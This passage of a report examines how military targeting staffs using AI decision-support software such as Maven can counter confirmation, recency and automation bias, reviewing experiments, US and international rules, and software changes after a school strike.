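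A countermeasure can look successful just because it makes people reject more advice. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and a new procedure leads reviewers to reject 20 more of the wrong ones but also 60 more of the right ones. If the 20 wrong targets are homes and the 60 right ones are bunkers that the force can strike next week, the procedure is well worth using. If the recommendations are to intercept incoming missiles, the same procedure could be disastrous. Speed also matters, because a staff under pressure is likely to drop a slow procedure.

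### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richard Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias. An analyst lists every plausible hypothesis across the top of a matrix and every item of evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst sets aside evidence that fits all the hypotheses equally well, such as men carrying boxes into a compound, because it can't help choose between them. The analyst then favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it rather than the one with the most evidence for it. Finally, the analyst checks whether the conclusion depends on one or two items of evidence and lists future observations that would change it.

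American and British government handbooks recommend the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested it on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half of the analysts, chosen at random, received a half-day of ACH training. All 50 then had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 clues, such as the man's language, were in each tribe.

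The last column of the table, which divides the correct probability by the population share, shows how strongly the clues alone supported each tribe.

| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability | Relative support from the clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 0.8 |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 1.5 |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 0.7 |

The clues supported Acanda about as strongly as Conda, but the man was almost six times as likely to be a Conda because the Conda population is so much larger. An analyst who ignored the population shares could easily have chosen the wrong tribe.

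Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose Conda, as did 8 of the 24 untrained analysts, so the training made almost no difference to accuracy. Only 3 of the trained analysts used the population shares, compared with 13 of the untrained ones. ACH has no step for such base rates, and following its steps may have drawn attention away from them. A targeting staff could make the same mistake with the walled compound, because the matrix would show that the software's tag fits a command post better than a home, but not that homes are four times as common.

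The training did have some benefits. Of the 25 trained analysts, 23 identified all the relevant evidence, compared with 17 of the untrained ones, and far more of them considered how well each item distinguished between the tribes. But only five followed ACH's rule of relying on the evidence against each hypothesis. Longer training might therefore have produced a different result.

The same analysts also estimated a probability for each tribe. The untrained group's estimates were slightly more accurate than the trained group's. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100 percent, and then combining the estimates of several analysts, reduced the average error by 61 percent. This takes little time, but the analysts have to make their estimates separately.

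Dhami and colleagues did not vary the order of the evidence, so their results do not show whether ACH reduces recency bias. Another experiment measured order effects, using the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to British intelligence staff and a scenario adapted from the prewar intelligence on Iraqi weapons. ACH made no statistically significant difference to order effects or confirmation bias. But the groups were small, so the experiment had only about a 45 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit.

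Earlier tests were smaller still. In the USS Iowa experiment, half of the participants filled in an ACH matrix. It reduced confirmation bias among people without analytic experience but not among the experienced analysts, who had shown less bias to begin with. It didn't seem to make people more willing to abandon a hypothesis. The matrix's layout may be part of the problem. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues tested different layouts on 161 people and found less confirmation bias when the hypotheses were in rows and the evidence in columns, the reverse of the usual ACH matrix.

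Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) can still be useful as a record, because a later reviewer can see which evidence the analyst considered. A staff shouldn't treat a completed matrix as a sign that the conclusion is free of bias.

### Making a team disagree

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down reasons why. The psychologist Gary Klein devised it to make criticism easier, since a junior officer who explains an imaginary failure isn't openly opposing the commander. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 people assessed a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did.

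Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. The experiment did not show that a premortem leads to plans that work better, and it did not measure order effects. A premortem seems best suited to a course of action or a whole class of targets, because four people spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would use about 667 hours of staff time.

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against a team's preferred view. After the Kabul strike, General Said wanted someone in the strike cell to do something similar. Experiments suggest that real disagreement works better. In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found that groups whose members truly disagreed sought more balanced information than groups that agreed but had a devil's advocate. In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), Nemeth,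 Connell and colleagues found that role-played dissent could even lead people to think of more arguments for their original view.

A staff can discount a devil's advocate's objections because it knows the advocate was assigned to object. Finding someone who already has doubts, such as the analyst who noticed the tank near Deir ez-Zor, and requiring the commander to answer those doubts may work better. This works only when somebody has doubts, so a devil's advocate may still be better than nothing when the staff fully agrees.

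*Countering Positive Confirmation Biases in Command Teams* (Chia, 2005) tested whether a shared display could bring out existing disagreements. The participants were 48 graduates of Singapore's staff college, mostly majors, in teams of four. Each team had one last drone flight, which could photograph 10 of the map's 64 squares, before it decided whether to commit its brigade or withdraw. The briefing encouraged the officers to believe that the enemy tanks on the map were the only ones in the area. Each officer chose 10 squares alone, and then the team agreed on a joint plan.

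A plan that looked only at the known tanks scored +10, and one that looked only for undetected tanks scored −10. The individual plans averaged 3.78. When the known tanks were close, the average was above 6, meaning officers spent about 80 percent of the flight on them. When the tanks were far away, the average was just above 2, or about 60 percent. Chia used closeness as a proxy for stress and concluded that stress increases confirmation bias. But nearby tanks are also a more urgent danger, so the officers may have had good reason to watch them, and the experiment had no correct plan to compare theirs with.

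The team saw a map of where its members' plans overlapped and differed before some discussions, and a map that merged the plans without showing the differences before others. Chia found the results encouraging, but the effect reached only p < 0.25, which is far too weak to show that either display worked. The paper reports an F value of 9.30, which would be highly significant, but this appears to be a mean square. Dividing it by the error term of 6.29 gives an F of about 1.48 and a p of about 0.24.

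In the trial sessions, teams that saw the differences between their plans discussed only those differences and neglected the reasons behind the choices they shared. An assumption that all four officers held, such as that there were no other tanks, could therefore go unexamined. The experiment did not measure order effects or include software that recommended a plan.

A team could offset recency by having two analysts read the same reports in opposite orders and averaging their estimates, although this method seems to be untested. In the earlier example of the belief-adjustment model, the intercepted call and the drone footage left the analyst at 32 percent in one order and 68 percent in the other, which average to the correct answer of 50 percent. Real analysts won't fit the model this closely, and the method doubles the reading time, but a large gap between the two estimates would at least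 warn the staff that order might be affecting its judgment.

### Training

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested computer games and instructional videos as training against bias. Some participants played a game in which they made judgments, received feedback on their biases and practiced avoiding them. Others watched a video. Most bias training only describes the biases and warns people about them. Each game or video covered three biases, and one set of three included confirmation bias. The games reduced bias by at least 32 percent immediately and by at least 24 percent two months or more later. The videos reduced it by at least 19 percent at both times.

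These were laboratory tests, which people may approach more carefully than their ordinary work. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) measured the game's effect on 290 graduate students who weren't expecting a test. Some played it before solving a business case modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and others played it afterward. Those who played it first were 29 percent less likely to choose the solution that confirmed the hypothesis suggested by the case.

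The gain from training carried over to an unannounced problem that didn't resemble the game. But that problem was a classroom exercise, and nobody has shown that the training improves targeting decisions. The training takes little time, since one session is enough to produce an effect. It did not cover automation bias or recency bias, so it shouldn't count as protection against them.

Experiencing a system's mistakes seems to reduce automation bias. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to diagnose faults in a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked more of the data behind its recommendations, though still not everything they should have. This is more direct evidence than the West Point comparison, in which nobody had assigned the cadets to training on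 AI.

A headquarters could plant known errors in exercises and tell staff afterward which ones they missed. Planting errors in a live target list would be a more realistic test, but the headquarters would need an extremely reliable way to remove them before anyone planned a strike.

Practice can also reduce recency bias. In the naval experiment by Wang and colleagues, the order effect disappeared by the time students had made 108 decisions with immediate feedback. Targeting staff could get that feedback by practicing on old cases with known outcomes. The cases would have to include strikes that hit the right target and targets that staff rightly rejected, or the training would teach people to doubt everything.

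### Recording a judgment before seeing the advice

A person who sees the software's answer first may never form an independent opinion. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged whether defendants were guilty, with support from what they believed was an AI system. Wrong advice made their judgments less accurate, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgment.

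*Who Goes First?* (2022), by Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, found a similar effect among 19 veterinary radiologists, but also a drawback. Those who recorded a provisional reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording a judgment can thus commit people to defending it, which is how confirmation bias begins. The later self-diagnosis experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, in which everyone judged first, found the related problem that people became more confident when the AI agreed with them.

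Recording a first judgment did not slow the radiologists down. It would probably add time in targeting, where analysts might have to open footage they would otherwise skip. At the earlier rate of two minutes per target, four analysts would need about eight hours to get through a list of 1,000.

The procedure also requires the staff to hide any existing label for the target, as well as the software's recommendation. If the target folder already says "naval facility", an analyst who writes down a judgment before seeing the software's ranking is still not judging independently. The analyst would first have to look at a recent, unlabeled image of the building. The headquarters could then compare first and final judgments to see how often the software had led staff to correct a mistake and how often it had led them to make one.

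Interfaces can force people to slow down before they accept an AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing the recommendation with an explanation did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A military that chooses software based on users' ratings could therefore reject the safest design.

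### Confidence levels and explanations

Showing a decision aid's confidence level can help people decide which of its recommendations to check. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports a test with 30 instructor pilots who used an imperfect aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the rest also saw its current confidence level. The second group stalled less often and was more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

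Results outside the cockpit are less encouraging. Yunfeng Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that confidence scores helped people trust an AI more when it was more likely to be right, but didn't by themselves make their joint decisions more accurate. If a person knows nothing the software doesn't, they can doubt a weak recommendation but not improve on it. An analyst who can open the footage has a better chance of improving on the recommendation.

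The confidence figure must also be accurate. If a system attaches "90 percent" to 1,000 labels, about 900 of them should be correct. A system that meets this standard on last year's images may fail once the enemy starts using decoys. The figure may also not reflect the age of the image. A recognition program could label an object a barracks with 99 percent confidence when the image is ten years old.

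Explanations carry a greater risk of making wrong advice more persuasive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations work better when they make an answer easy to verify. For the walled compound, a button that opens the relevant seconds of drone footage would make the answer easy to verify, but a confident paragraph about "patterns consistent with command activity" would not.

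### Showing the date and origin of data

A target folder should show when someone last observed a place, which often differs from when someone last edited its entry. It should also link each assessment to its original source, so that staff can tell when two reports rest on the same one. No published experiment seems to have tested whether these measures reduce bias in a targeting staff, so the case for them rests on reasoning about how the errors arise.

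Suppose a label is 95 percent reliable when new, and the staff requires at least 90 percent before relying on it. If 3 percent of such sites change to civilian use each year, the label falls below that standard after about 21 months. If 10 percent change, it falls below after about six months. Software could calculate this time limit for each kind of site and block nominations that rely on older labels until someone had looked at a new image. The staff would need only a rough estimate of how often sites change.

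In the worked example of combined biases, a display showing that the analyst's note and the refreshed flag both came from the morning's image could have lowered the staff's estimate from 94 to 73 percent. Discounting the footage would still have misled the staff.

Displaying dates does not guarantee that people will use them well. Participants in the bead experiments gave too much weight to the latest evidence even though they could see all the earlier evidence. A prominent date could even strengthen recency bias if staff treat the newest item as the best, regardless of what it shows.

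### Accountability and independent review

People check automated advice more carefully when they expect to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. In the flight-monitoring task in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), participants held accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors. The benefit depends on what people are accountable for, so an officer judged mainly on targets per day has little reason to slow down and check.

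The earlier experiment with professional pilots found no significant effect of accountability imposed by the researchers, so the evidence is mixed. Lerner and Tetlock's review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) helps explain such differences. Accountability improves thinking most when people know before they decide that they will have to justify how they reached the decision to an audience whose views they don't know. These conditions aren't all met when a staff knows its commander's preferred target, or when accountability consists only of punishment after a bad strike.

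Accountability may also affect recency bias. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter that combines earlier studies of order effects, concludes that these effects probably depend on accountability, the amount of information, and whether people must rely on memory. It finds no convincing evidence that order effects or confirmation bias work differently in intelligence analysis than elsewhere, which makes the experiments with students somewhat more relevant to a headquarters.

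Civilian-harm specialists offer another kind of check, but no controlled experiment seems to have measured how many wrong targets they catch. Their value depends heavily on their independence from the ordinary review. If 40 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and the ordinary review misses 36, a separate team that looks at fresh imagery and catches half of those would leave 18, while a team that reads the same target folder and accepts the same label might catch none.

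### International and American rules

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, mentions automation bias by name. States that endorse it agree that they should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of that bias. The declaration isn't legally binding, and it doesn't set a minimum time for review or require anyone to test whether the training works.

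The talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have not yet produced binding rules on autonomous weapons. Even if they do, rules limited to such weapons would not cover most decision support systems, because a person still approves each strike. Automation bias is a problem in these systems because it can distort that person's judgment.

American policy has a similar gap. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, not the software that proposes targets. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a guide to the AI rules in the annual US defense bill, describes a broader requirement in the 2026 act. The Pentagon must develop a standard way to assess its AI models by June 2027 and assess its major systems by January 2028. A major system is one that at least 500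 people in the department use in a year, so the 2028 deadline could exclude a powerful tool with few users.

Congress did not say how well a system must perform. An assessment could report that a model is 95 percent accurate without showing how many of its errors a tired reviewer would catch. The Pentagon would have to test the model and its users together to learn that. Basumallik and colleagues say that a January 2026 strategy memo by Defense Secretary Hegseth, which includes the phrase "speed wins", adds pressure in the opposite direction.

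The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed more detailed rules in its draft of the 2027 bill. The draft, finished on 10 June, would require human supervision, a way to stop the system, and records of the data and logic behind target selection (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The draft includes substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. He wanted to keep people in authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026).

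The requirement for human authority would do little against automation bias, since people already had that authority in every case involving decision support. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses similarly warned Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough. The records would be more useful. After the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq, the military said it could not tell whether Maven had supported the strike. Records of near misses would also give staff some of the feedback they now lack.

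Good rules also need people to enforce them. The committee wanted the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that these systems work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

In October, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the 2027 bill. The House text of 8 December, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has research provisions for a repository of test data, a demonstration of a "warfighting data ecosystem", and a pilot program on data security for AI systems. Better data could prevent some mistaken labels, but these provisions don't address how an officer reviews a recommendation.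 The Senate committee's rules will bind the Pentagon only if the enacted law contains them.

### The changes after Minab

After the strike on the school, Palantir worked with Central Command and the Pentagon office responsible for Maven to change the software in dozens of ways. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Bloomberg, says the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more open-source information about civilian activity and tightened the procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a commander authorizes a strike.

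These changes address the errors that reportedly led to the strike. Open-source information might have revealed the school, and a mandatory refresh would have given someone a reason to look at a newer image. But the military has not published any test of the changes, such as one measuring how many known outdated labels the software finds. Some defense officials and outside experts still fear that bad intelligence could cause another such strike.

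Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative target database. If an analyst rejects a target because Maven flags it, the wrong label can remain in the database and reappear on the next list. An analyst's 2019 note about the school never reached that database. A named person needs to be responsible for correcting the original entry.

### Does an AI check remove the dependence?

Using AI to check AI-assisted targets can reduce the number of mistakes, but it mostly shifts staff's dependence to the AI check. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Now that the software has such a function, staff have a better reason to expect a warning and may be even less likely to check for themselves when none appears, which would be an omission error.

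The table shows how this could work, using invented figures for a list of 1,000 targets, 40 of them wrong. Without an AI checker, the staff catches half the errors. With one, the staff corrects every error the checker flags but becomes less careful and catches only a tenth of the rest.

| Arrangement | Errors the checker flags | Other errors the staff catches | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
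| No checker | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Checker that finds 70% of errors | 28 | 1 | 11 |
| Checker that finds 30% of errors | 12 | 3 | 25 |

The good checker cuts the remaining errors almost in half even though the staff has become careless, while the poor one leaves more errors than there would be without a checker. With these figures, a checker has to find at least 44 percent of the errors to make up for the staff's reduced attention.

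A checker's performance depends on whether it has different evidence from the system it checks. A checker that compares a label with last week's satellite image can find a school missing from the database. If it only rereads the database, it will repeat the mistake, and its agreement may make the staff more confident. Using a model from another company helps less than it seems to if both models rely on the same outdated entry.

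False alarms are another problem. If the better checker in the table also flagged 10 percent of the 960 correct targets, it would raise 96 false alarms along with its 28 valid warnings. Fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right, and a hurried staff might start to dismiss them, as Central Command's officers reportedly dismissed the warnings about old data.

A staff can test its checker by fully examining a random sample of the targets the checker passed. If the poor checker raised no false alarms, 28 of the 988 targets it passed would be wrong. Fully examining 100 of the 988 would find at least one error about 95 percent of the time and would take 25 hours at 15 minutes per target. The examiners should not know what the checker concluded, and they need evidence that it did not use.

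### The measures compared

The table lists the main countermeasures and the bias each one addresses. "Strength of evidence" means how strong the evidence is that a measure reduces that bias, not how widely militaries use it.

| Measure | Bias addressed | Strength of evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Confirmation bias | Weak; small tests found little benefit | Omits base rates and did not reduce order effects |
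| Premortem | Overconfidence in a plan | One experiment | Lower confidence may not mean a better plan |
| Devil's advocate | Confirmation bias | Moderate, from laboratory groups | Works less well than real disagreement |
| Training game | Confirmation bias | Fairly strong for students | No test on operational decisions |
| Practice with known answers | Recency bias | One experiment with students | Needs many cases with quick feedback |
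| Own judgment first | Automation bias | Moderate; several experiments, none on real targeting | People may also reject right advice |
| Confidence levels and explanations | Automation bias | Mixed | Explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive |
| Date and origin of data | Recency bias and double counting | No direct test | People can see older evidence and still underweight it |
| Accountability for accuracy | Automation bias | Mixed | Had no significant effect on professional pilots |
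| Independent civilian-harm review | Confirmation and automation bias | No controlled test | Adds little if reviewers rely on the same label |
| AI check of targets | Automation bias | No published test | Staff may trust the lack of a warning |
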